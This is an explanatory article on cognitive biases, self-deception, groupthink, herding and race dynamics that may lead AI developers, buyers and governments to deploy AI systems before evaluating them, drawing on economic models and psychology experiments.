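# Motivated reasoning and cognitive biases that favour rapid AI deployment over evaluation

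## What is claimed, and how a bias can be told from a reasonable bet

Motivated reasoning means unconsciously seeking, weighing or remembering evidence in ways that favour the conclusion one wants. Psychologists have studied it for decades, often in politics and health. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think it helps explain why companies and governments are putting AI systems to work so fast. They argue that the people who build, buy and fund AI want it to succeed. This wish, they say, along with less emotional errors of judgement, leads those people to deploy a system (release it to real users) before anyone has properly evaluated it (tested what it can do and how it fails).

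The claim is that decision-makers overrate what AI can usefully do, underrate what can go wrong, and value speed too highly against checking. One can accept any of these three parts without the others. Four groups make the decisions. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic choose when a model is ready for release, firms that buy AI choose which work to hand over to it, investors choose which developers to fund, and governments both buy AI and write the rules for it. A buyer who overrates a model mostly wastes the firm's own money, whereas a developer who underrates a danger exposes everyone who uses the model to it.

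Choosing speed over further testing can be reasonable. Suppose a developer could run one more round of tests on a model that has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. The tests would catch the flaw half the time, and a flaw that reached customers would cost $100 million. The tests are then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million, so the developer should run them if the delay costs $1 million. A manager who puts the chance of a flaw at 1 per cent will value the tests at $0.5 million and release at once. If the evidence supported 5 per cent, that manager has made an error, and if the wish to ship produced the lower figure, the error is motivated reasoning. A second manager, who accepts the 5 per cent but faces a delay costing $5 million, will also release at once and has made no error. A third, who releases because other people are expected to bear most of the loss, may be selfish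 but has made no error either. An outside observer who sees only the releases cannot tell which manager was biased.

### The terms

An AI professional quoted in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of how practitioners experience bias in their work, said, "Developers want to believe in their models." Wanting a conclusion to be true can change the standard of proof people apply to it, though it does not let them believe whatever they like. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's account that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept an unwelcome conclusion, but only whether it allows them to accept a welcome one. A team reasons this way when it accepts a good safety result on the first run but reruns a bad one until it improves.

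Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an experiment by Peter Wason, whose subjects were told that 2-4-6 fitted a rule and had to discover the rule by proposing triplets of their own. A typical subject would suspect "numbers rising by two", try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the wrong rule. The real rule was that the numbers had to be in ascending order, and only 21 per cent of subjects found it. They had no reason to want any particular rule to be true. A developer who believes that a model writes secure code, and tests it only on the kinds of program it has already handled well, makes the same mistake.

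Over-extrapolation is wrongly inferring from an AI's success on some tasks that it will succeed on others. A law firm might see a model summarise contracts well, ask it to find precedents, and receive invented ones. Escalation of commitment, or the sunk-cost effect, is continuing a failing course because of what one has already spent on it, as when a bank keeps a chatbot that its customers hate because it has paid for two years of development. A status motive is the wish to look advanced, or not to look behind, to peers, investors or employers. It may be the only reason a chief executive announces an AI strategy a month after a competitor does. Pro-innovation bias is the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation, quickly and without changing it. An education ministry shows this bias if it treats every school that declines an AI tutor as backward and never asks whether the tutor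 suits the school.

Overconfidence needs more care, because researchers use the word for three different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate them:

- Overestimation is rating one's performance too high. A developer expects its new model to settle 50 of 100 customer complaints, and it settles 30.
- Overplacement is rating one's rank among others too high. A developer believes its model is the safest on the market when half of its rivals have safer ones.
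- Overprecision is rating one's estimates as too precise. A manager gives ranges for the time that AI tools will save, is 90 per cent sure of each, and is wrong about half of them.

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they turn out to be right. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of 100 AI systems a 90 per cent chance of passing an outside test, about 90 should pass. People are usually much worse calibrated. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which subjects gave 1,000 ranges, each of which they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside the range 426 times, compared with the 20 or so expected from good calibration.

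The three errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and believe they did better than others. If this carries over to AI, a developer could overrate its own safety work and still believe it was behind its competitors.

They also show that an overestimate can come from sound reasoning. Someone who expects a score of *m* beforehand, and then gets a noisy signal *y* of the true score, should settle on a weighted average:

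estimate = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

Here *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the noise in the signal. The same model can be applied to a buyer of AI in place of Moore and Healy's quiz-taker. Suppose the buyer expects an AI agent to complete 5 tasks out of 10, runs a short trial, and gives the expectation and the trial equal weight. The buyer will on average estimate 4 if the agent's true score is 3, and 7 if it is 9. Neither error shows a bias, so even careful buyers would be expected to overrate AI on the tasks it does badly. Evidence of a bias has to show that the errors lean the same way over hard and easy tasks together.

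### How the idea developed

Everett Rogers, who studied how new products and practices spread, described pro-innovation bias in his own field in a 1971 book with Floyd Shoemaker, and returned to it at length in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983). Agencies that promote innovations had paid for much of the field's research, and a product that spreads leaves far more records to study than one that people reject. Anyone who collects case studies of AI adoption has the same problem with records. Rogers's worst example is infant formula. In campaigns based partly on diffusion research, manufacturers advertised bottle feeding to poor families in Latin America, Africa and Asia as the habit of modern, prosperous households. In many countries, bottle feeding rose from 5 per cent of babies to more than half. Families without clean water or enough money used diluted formula and contaminated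 bottles, and diarrhoea killed many of the babies.

Rogers did not conclude that quick adoption is foolish. In the field's classic study, hybrid corn paid off for every farmer. But he thought researchers had neglected people's reasons for adopting things, and he cited work which found that prestige weighed heavily in American health organisations' decisions to start new programmes. He suspected that profit mattered more in private firms, but too few people had studied the question for him to say.

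In an essay drafted by August 2006, Yudkowsky applied the psychology of judgement to global catastrophes. He argued that people do not reason any better when human survival is at stake, and he included himself. He had once put a 90 per cent chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By the time of the essay, he considered this estimate "complete gibberish" because he could not say where he had got the numbers.

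In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch listed several biases in a draft of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a long research agenda. He chose effects that had held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, because many well-known psychology results had not. He worried that a team might deploy an AI too powerful for anyone to stop, without realising how powerful it was or that its aims conflicted with human survival. Under an illusion of control, the team would overestimate its chances of success. Scope insensitivity, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the size of a harm, would distort its sense of the stakes, though Critch allowed that this could exaggerate a risk as well as shrink it. Escalation of commitment, to which software teams seem especially prone, would keep the team on a design that was hard to make safe. The mere-exposure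 effect, in which people grow fonder of what they see often, would make a system feel safe after months of work on it. Optimism bias would lead the developers to believe that disasters happen to other people. Critch cut the list at the request of a prospective coauthor, who argued that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science and who later left the paper.

Zoé Roy-Stang and Jim Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extended the list of biases in Yudkowsky's essay and added remedies. Research outside AI indicates that the illusion of control gets worse under stress and competition. Roy-Stang and Davies therefore suggest that developers racing to release a product may overestimate how predictable it is and test it too little.

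Neither Critch nor Roy-Stang and Davies measured any of this among AI developers. They argued that biases psychologists had found elsewhere should appear here too. Roy-Stang and Davies propose some of the missing experiments. In one, people would play a game with AI partners that follow 100, 90 or 80 per cent of their instructions, and then rate how much control they had.

### Why the direction of the error matters

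A long enough list of biases can explain any mistake. Roy-Stang and Davies point out that confirmation bias could also lead people to treat a few rare failures as proof that AI is uncontrollable, and to add needless precautions to safe products. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) sorts 90 biases into 15 categories. One covers programmers who rank the answers of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, above human judgement because the system is built on mathematics. Another covers programmers who overvalue their own judgement and work. The claim that biases favour rapid deployment is therefore meaningful only if it predicts the direction of the errors.

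Several developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said stronger safeguards will apply. A developer biased toward acceleration would rate its model high when judging whether customers should buy it, and low when judging whether it has reached a threshold. A general tendency to overrate AI would not be enough to favour rapid deployment. Someone who overrates a model will expect it to be both more useful and more dangerous, because the skill that lets it repair software also lets it find weaknesses to attack. A developer who overrated its models across the board would announce too early that they had crossed a threshold, and would slow itself down.

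This test works only if both ratings concern the same ability. A developer can say, without contradicting itself, that a model is excellent at drafting letters and no help to someone building a weapon. A fairer test would compare what the developer tells customers with what it tells safety reviewers about how well the model programs without supervision.

If developers describe their model as both useful and harmless, their motive is still unclear. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Finucane and colleagues, who gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the risks were higher also judged the benefits to be smaller, though they had read nothing about benefits. The pattern also held in the other direction, and it was much stronger under time pressure. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which one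 overall feeling about a thing replaces separate judgements of its good and bad sides. So developers might rate their model useful and harmless merely because they like it, with no thought of the release date. Or they might know the truth and tell customers one thing and regulators another, which is salesmanship rather than self-deception.

### Rival explanations and three questions

Salesmanship belongs to the first of three rival explanations, which is incentives. A firm may see the danger clearly and release anyway because a competitor will take the market if it waits. Another practitioner in *Beyond the Algorithm* describes the position of an employee who has noticed a bias: "You can point it out, but must still deliver the product." The second explanation is optimist selection, in which whoever most overestimates an action's value tends to be the one who takes it, even when errors are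 unbiased on average. Among ten laboratories with honest but noisy estimates, the most optimistic will tend to release first. The third is that the optimists may have been right, and further testing would have wasted time.

Yudkowsky closes by warning readers not to skip that last possibility. He advises showing first that opponents have their facts wrong, because "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The warning applies to critics of rapid deployment as much as to its advocates. In practice, following it means asking three questions about every study.

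1. Is there a true value to compare the judgement with? If executives say that AI will transform their business, nobody can call them wrong until someone measures what it did. Seth Herd, in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is in predictions of AI's impact. If he is right, the bias will be strongest where it is hardest to prove.
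2. Were the subjects real decision-makers? Students and online volunteers can reveal how a bias works, but they have no product to ship and no colleagues to overrule them. Their errors could be larger or smaller than a developer's.
3. Did the error change a decision? The manager who mistook a 5 per cent chance of a flaw for 1 per cent went wrong only because the delay cost between $0.5 million and $2.5 million. Had it cost less, both figures would have led to more tests. Had it cost more, neither would.

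*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) provides some of the evidence needed to tell a bias from a reasonable bet by comparing the risks that developers report with the harms recorded in the news. Failures of capability and safety made up 37 per cent of the reported risks and 24 per cent of the recorded harms. Discrimination and toxic output made up over 44 per cent and 27 per cent. All other kinds of harm therefore made up less than a fifth of the reported risks but about half of the recorded harms. The risks come from real developers, and the news provides a rough benchmark, though journalists are selective about which harms they cover. But the gap may only reflect developers' daily work of building and testing models, and could arise without motivated reasoning. Because the figures are only shares of the risks and harms listed, they also do not show whether developers think AI is safer than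 it is, or whether any of them released a model sooner because of the risks they left out.

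## Theory: how optimism leads to early deployment

Economists, philosophers and management scholars have modelled several ways a group can release something it should have held back. Self-deception is one, but random error and imitation can lead to the same result without it. Most of these models concern investors, employees or scientists, so extending them to AI developers takes some care.

### Beliefs chosen for comfort

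Looking forward to a success is pleasant even if the success never comes. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, build a theory of belief on this fact. Their investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one, looks forward to the payoff for a while, and then receives it. The investor's wellbeing is the average of the two experiences:

wellbeing = ½ × (satisfaction expected under the investor's beliefs) + ½ × (satisfaction expected under the true probabilities)

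The same beliefs also determine how much the investor puts into the risky asset, so the investor cannot enjoy being optimistic and still invest as cautiously as a sceptic would. Brunnermeier and Parker calculate which beliefs maximise the investor's wellbeing, and assume that the investor adopts them unconsciously. In their model, people can misjudge the probability of an outcome only if that outcome is possible, so someone can feel sure of winning the lottery only after buying a ticket.

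The best beliefs are typically somewhat too optimistic, because a small error near the ideal decision does little harm, while every bit of optimism adds pleasure. Suppose a developer who overestimates a product's chance of success by *x* percentage points gains *x* units of pleasure and loses 0.1*x*² units through worse decisions. An error of 1 point then brings a gain of 1 and a loss of only 0.1. The net gain is largest at 5 points and falls to zero at 10. If the losses were five times as large, the net gain would peak at 1 point.

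In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, investors take bigger risks than realists would. They also favour bets that offer a small chance of an enormous gain, even some that lose money on average. An AI start-up often looks like such a bet. The more important prediction for safety is that people's beliefs become more accurate the more their errors hurt them. A developer would then be expected to judge its own revenue more realistically than harm to strangers, because it loses out itself if the revenue forecast is wrong.

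Under this theory, people can be optimistic about opposite outcomes. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, a risky asset has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. Identical investors split into two camps. Of these investors, 78 per cent buy the asset and put that chance at 82 per cent, while the rest bet against it and put the chance at 38 per cent. Both camps are too optimistic about their own bets. By the same reasoning, a critic who has staked a career on AI failing is tempted to overestimate the chance of being right, as is a founder who has staked one on its success.

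### Denial that spreads through a company

An employee who ignores bad news on her own may soon be put right by her colleagues. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when they will join her instead. The members of his group work on a joint project, and each receives

payoff = *θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × colleagues' average effort]

less the cost of the effort. Here *θ* is the value of the project and 1 − *α* is the share of a member's payoff that depends on other people. Everyone sees the same news about *θ*. When it is bad, a member can accept it and stop work, or push it out of mind, carry on, and enjoy some more hope.

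Colleagues can reinforce each other's denial of bad news, a pattern Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion". For example, an engineer at an AI company might have most of her savings in its shares when a test reveals a serious flaw in its next model. If her colleagues will respond by delaying the launch, she faces a modest loss and can bear to acknowledge the flaw. If they will launch regardless, she faces lawsuits, a recall and perhaps worthless shares, none of which she can prevent alone. The test result is then more painful to accept, so she has more reason to ignore it. By ignoring it, she adds to the damage that her colleagues would have to acknowledge, which gives them more reason to ignore it too.

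Groupthink arises only if pressing on after bad news does harm. When extra effort is still useful, as in a losing sports team, other people's optimism makes the bad news less bad and so easier to accept. Bénabou therefore distinguishes groupthink from morale, and suggests that the same can-do spirit may help a young firm but endanger it later, when the stakes have grown.

If pressing on does do harm, a group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

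(1 − *q*) × (*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*L)

and its members' taste for hope is neither very weak nor very strong. In this condition *q* is the chance of good news, and *θ*H and *θ*L are the project's values after good and bad news. Suppose that good news has an 80 per cent chance and that the two values are 1 and −1. The left side is then 0.4. If more than 40 per cent of each member's payoff depends on colleagues, two companies with the same staff and the same test results could respond in opposite ways.

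Denial should be most common where people's fates are closely tied and leaving is hard, as when staff hold shares they cannot sell. Bénabou also expects it around new and complex technologies that usually make money but carry a small risk of disaster. He expects beliefs to spread from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs through a manager's delusions, while a worker's delusions do the manager little harm. A chief executive who dismisses a bad test result would therefore do more damage than a junior engineer who does. Group members gain from protecting dissenters in advance, even though they may all want to silence them once there is bad news to report.

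Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is one of Bénabou's examples. Its employees held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at almost any time. Sincere denial could explain this, but so could the inertia of people who never look at their pensions. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market.

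His model also covers only losses that reach the group. If an AI system harms outsiders without leading to a lawsuit, a ban or a lost customer for its developer, the harm does not threaten the value of the engineer's shares. Owning them therefore gives her no reason to deny the harm or to prevent it.

### The most optimistic developer goes first

A bad release can also come from a group in which everybody is honest and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine *N* people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value *V* with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The highest estimate decides the outcome, so optimist selection gets stronger as the group grows. The chance that at least one person takes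 a harmful action is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*.

Suppose that deploying an AI system has a true value of −1, and that five developers estimate this value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each developer deploys if its estimate is positive, which requires an error greater than +1 and has a probability of 16 per cent. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42 per cent, so the probability that at least one deploys is 58 per cent.

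If all five developers share an optimistic bias of 0.5, a random error of just over 0.5 is enough to make a developer deploy. The probability of deployment therefore rises to 31 per cent for one developer and 84 per cent for at least one of the five.

Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the companies read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. Correlation weakens the effect of numbers:

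| Who can deploy | Chance of a wrong deployment, no shared bias | With a shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 16% | 31% |
| Five, independent errors | 58% | 84% |
| Five, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 41% | 65% |
| Five, identical errors | 16% | 31% |

Five developers who make identical errors are no more dangerous than one. But they will all be wrong at the same time, and a single occasion can't show whether they share a random error or a bias. Telling the two apart takes a record of many releases, because only random errors average out.

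Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could take a majority vote, but this works better against independent errors than against a shared bias. If the five developers with independent errors voted, the chance of a wrong deployment would fall from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. With the shared bias it would still be 17 per cent, more than the 16 per cent for a single unbiased developer. Developers who cannot consult one another could demand a higher estimate before acting. For a typical case in which good and bad proposals are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. A developer that knows about optimist selection and ignores it is therefore making a mistake, even if its estimate is unbiased.

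Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that pessimism can cancel the effect, though they think such cases may be rare. With a shared pessimistic bias of 0.5, a single developer's chance of wrongly deploying falls to 7 per cent, but the chance that at least one of five developers with independent errors does so is still 29 per cent.

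A release is also weak evidence that anybody was wrong. If the system were worth +1, at least one of the five unbiased developers would almost certainly deploy it. An observer who initially thought the two values equally likely should, after a release, put the chance that the system was good at 63 per cent. By the same mathematics, if any one of five regulators could block a system worth +1, and their errors were like the developers', at least one would wrongly block it 58 per cent of the time.

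Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument: people who acted against the opinion of their peers have often brought about what everyone now regards as progress. They reply that successes may simply be easier to remember, and that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that they benefited from a push towards independent action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the objection in its argument. Neither side has a representative list of cases. For every celebrated maverick there may be several people like Thomas Austin, who started a plague of rabbits in Australia when he released a dozen or two in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

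The model fits the release of an AI system's weights, the numbers needed to run it, better than the launch of a paid chatbot. One company's release makes the weights available to everyone, and nobody can undo it. A company can withdraw a chatbot, and rival chatbots add to its effects rather than duplicating them. The fit is also imperfect because commercial developers profit from their releases, while the people in the model care only about the common good.

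### Fashion and reputation

Another reason for firms to buy AI quickly is that other firms have already bought it. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) complained that pro-innovation bias had made it hard for researchers to ask how organisations come to adopt inefficient innovations or reject efficient ones. He argued that good and bad reasons for adoption can coexist. A useful technology can therefore spread partly through fashion.

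Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, modelled the idea mathematically. In their model, each adoption adds to the pressure on those who have not adopted. Some of them fear looking different, while others fear that competitors will profit from the innovation and leave them with below-average results.

For example, suppose ten insurers are considering an AI claims system. One values it at 1, and the others at −1, −2, −3 and so on down to −9. Each adoption adds 1 to the system's appeal for the remaining firms, and a firm buys once its own valuation plus this added appeal reaches zero. The first firm buys, which brings the second up to zero. The second firm's purchase brings in the third, and so on until all ten own a system that nine of them considered a waste of money. This happens even though no firm has a false belief about the system. It also depends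 on a small difference in one firm's opinion, because if the second firm had valued the system at −2, only the first would have bought it.

Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's simulations suggest that any innovation can spread through a bandwagon if its returns are ambiguous. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* extends their model and still produces bandwagons when potential adopters hear that others have lost money. This should apply to AI as long as buyers find it hard to measure what it has done for them.

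Managers may also imitate one another to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe managers who ignore their private information and copy other managers' investments. In their model, employers cannot tell which managers are able. Able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while the others receive only noise, so two managers who agree look more able than two who differ. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums this up as "Share the blame". A manager who doubts an AI system that a competitor has just bought will look unlucky if they buy it too and both purchases fail, but incompetent if they refuse and turn out to be wrong.

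Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding does not generally depend on able managers seeing the same thing, so it may be more widespread than Scharfstein and Stein's argument implied. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with strong reputations will copy less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. On that view, a celebrated executive would be freer than an obscure one to turn down a fashionable AI product. Herding can also cause delay. If the first respected firm in an industry decides to wait, concern for reputation gives the others a reason to wait too.

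### A race between clear-sighted developers

The strongest alternative to explanations based on bias is a race in which every developer sees the danger accurately and cuts safety anyway. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

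Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at

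*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 and five teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time even though no team has underestimated anything. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08. It would be 0.2 if all five stayed fully safe, but a team that did so alone would hand victory to a rival. If there were only two teams, neither would take any risks. Halving the enmity among five teams cuts the risk of disaster to 20 per cent. If each of the five fully hostile teams learns its own skill, the extra knowledge raises the risk from 60 to 67 per cent.

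These numbers depend on the stark assumptions that there is a single prize and that, when *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a catastrophe. Few developers would admit to holding that view. But the model shows that cutting safety, even to a level that every participant regrets, does not prove bias.

### Telling bias from incentive

The race model and the models of self-deception predict the same releases, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from what people believe. One possible source is the choices developers make for themselves, away from customers and regulators. Bénabou cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, who examined the home purchases of mortgage securitisation managers. If these managers had knowingly sold bad assets for their bonuses, they should have been wary of buying houses themselves. They were more likely to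 buy at the peak than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. This is good evidence that they believed in the boom, but it does not show that they believed in it because they wanted to. Misleading data at work may have convinced them.

An equivalent for AI would be whether the staff who call a model safe let it handle their own medical records or bank accounts. Their shareholdings would be weaker evidence, because someone can expect a product to be both profitable and dangerous. Confidential forecasts would be better evidence, especially if staff wrote them before the company chose a launch date. If developers cut safety only because of a race, their private risk estimates should be about as high as those of outside experts. If managers are merely following a fashion, their private comments should include doubts that they leave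 out of their business plans.

Bets can also reveal sincere belief. Someone who exaggerates only to make a sale has a reason to stop when a researcher pays for accurate predictions. Bénabou cites experiments in which people's predictions favoured the outcome that would benefit them, even though they earned more for being right. If a bias survives such payments, it is probably more than salesmanship. A bias that disappears may still have been sincere, because Brunnermeier and Parker expect sincere self-deception to shrink too when mistakes have worse consequences.

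To separate motivated reasoning from over-extrapolation most cleanly, researchers could give the same test results to two randomly chosen groups of engineers, telling one group that the model is their own company's and the other that it belongs to a firm they have never heard of. Over-extrapolation should affect both groups equally, whereas motivated reasoning should make the first group judge the model more generously. Bénabou reports a similar contrast in experiments where people learned how they ranked in intelligence or beauty. They gave bad news too little weight when the ranking was real, but the bias disappeared when the experimenters had assigned ranks at random.

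To detect optimist selection, researchers need estimates from the developers who held back as well as from the one who released. If the average of all the estimates is about right and only the releaser's is too high, selection alone can explain the error. If even the cautious developers were too optimistic, they probably shared a bias or a source of bad information.

Bias and incentive may also reinforce each other. A developer who is sure that a rival will release next month may decide to release whatever the tests show. Accurate beliefs about the danger would not change that decision, so the developer loses nothing by being overoptimistic, and Brunnermeier and Parker's theory predicts a lot of overoptimism in such cases. The overoptimism could still matter later if the rival dropped out, because a developer who was by then convinced that its model was safe might see no reason to use the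 extra time for testing.

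## Laboratory evidence on motivated reasoning and sunk costs outside AI

Claims about AI developers' biases rely on experiments about politics, lawsuits, company accounts and failing projects, most of them with students. Nobody has run the direct test, which would randomly give some AI companies' boards a reason to want a particular conclusion and compare how they and other boards read the same evidence.

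### Wanting a conclusion to be true

By the 1970s psychologists had many studies in which people drew flattering conclusions about themselves. Critics replied that ordinary beliefs could explain all of these results. A student who has always passed her exams has good reason to blame one failure on bad luck, whether or not doing so protects her pride.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people who want a conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and do not notice that they would have recalled different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures. But Kunda thought that people have to be able to justify the conclusion to a neutral observer, and that strong evidence often forces them to give it up. If so, a product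 team could explain away an ambiguous safety test result more easily than a public failure of its model.

Political psychologists measure motivated reasoning by varying only whether the evidence is welcome. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) asked supporters and opponents of capital punishment to rate the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. Only the studies' results varied, and both groups rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with them. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments of this kind with over 18,000 participants. The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it was 0.245, and it was almost the same for liberals and conservatives. This corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen rating of welcome information would be more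 favourable than a randomly chosen rating of unwelcome information about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

The critics' objection still has some force, because a supporter of the death penalty who has read ten studies showing that it deters murder has grounds to suspect a flaw in an eleventh that disagrees. Andrew Little proved in 2025 that when researchers don't know what people believed beforehand, the same judgements could have come from someone with different prior beliefs and no preferred conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, list how to distinguish motivated reasoning from the effects of prior beliefs as one of three basic questions that the field has yet to settle.

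A few experiments separate the effect of preferences from that of prior beliefs. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) asked people to test a rule by choosing which of four cards to turn over, a puzzle that most people fail because they do not look for a counterexample. When the rule implied that they might die young, about half of participants chose the right cards, compared with about 15 per cent when it did not. The right cards are the same whatever one believes about the rule, so prior belief cannot easily explain the difference. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs separately and found that preferences independently affected how they rated a study's methods. At least part of what the older experiments found therefore seems to be motivated reasoning in the strict sense. The card results also suggest that people who would be worse off if an AI system worked as advertised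 are the best placed to find its flaws.

### Choosing evidence and attacking it

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, observed the bias in two experiments, with 126 and 136 students. Each student could open 8 of 16 hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action, knowing only which organisation each argument came from. The researchers told them to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Even so, the third of students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control read, on average, six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

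The students then rated eight arguments, four on each side, about whichever issue they had not yet read about. Those with the most knowledge or the strongest views spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50 per cent) longer on each argument they disagreed with than on the others. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge had the students write down their thoughts. The students wrote more thoughts about arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all the extra ones were objections. After rating the arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable students held views about 27 per cent more extreme than before, although they had read as many arguments for it as against it.

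Checking an unwelcome claim more carefully can be reasonable. Taber and Lodge accept that people who have thought hard about a subject may be right to trust their old conclusions over an opponent's new argument. The arguments in their study came from real interest groups, so they differed in more than the side they took. Ditto and colleagues left Taber and Lodge's work out of their pooled result because they wanted more closely matched materials.

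Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 300 comparisons of what people choose to read or hear. On average, people preferred information that agreed with them by 0.36 standard deviations. They convert this into an odds ratio of 1.92, meaning that people were almost twice as likely to pick it as information that disagreed with them. Dolores Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau that people will look at the other side "one out of three times, or close to that".

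The preference for supporting information varied widely. It reversed to −0.39 when the opposing information was more useful for the task, as it is for someone preparing for a debate. A safety reviewer who must defend a model before a hostile regulator has a similar use for bad news, unlike a colleague writing the launch announcement. The preference was 0.46 on political questions but only 0.20 on business ones, so figures from politics may overstate the bias in a purchasing department. It was also stronger on questions tied to people's values, at 0.51 compared with 0.24 on other questions. Some founders regard AI as a matter of values, so they might choose what to read more as voters do than as purchasing managers do.

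### Working for one side

A developer judging its own product is more like a lawyer judging a client's case than like a voter. In most studies of lawyers, the experimenter assigns the sides, so participants cannot have chosen a side because they were already optimistic about it. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to argue for one side or the other in a mock Supreme Court hearing, or to sit as judges. After 40 minutes or less on the case, more than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win. Fewer than 20 per cent of those representing the respondent agreed, and the share of judges who did was in between.

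Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments showing that the bias arises as people read evidence, if they already know which side they are on. Pairs of participants read the evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued for $100,000. They predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle. When they knew their roles before reading, the motorcyclist's side predicted about $18,600 more than the defendant's side, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Both groups had the same reasons to bluff, so bluffing does not explain the difference.

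These errors were expensive because both sides lost money when they failed to settle. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, also found that negotiators endured a strike that cost them both for longer when their ideas of a fair deal were more self-serving. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a study of real negotiators, in which researchers asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. The unions named districts where teachers earned about $700 a year more than in those the boards named, and strikes were more common where the two lists were further apart. These negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides, and some may have been posturing for the researchers. But they had real jobs and money at stake, and their errors went in the same direction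 as the students'.

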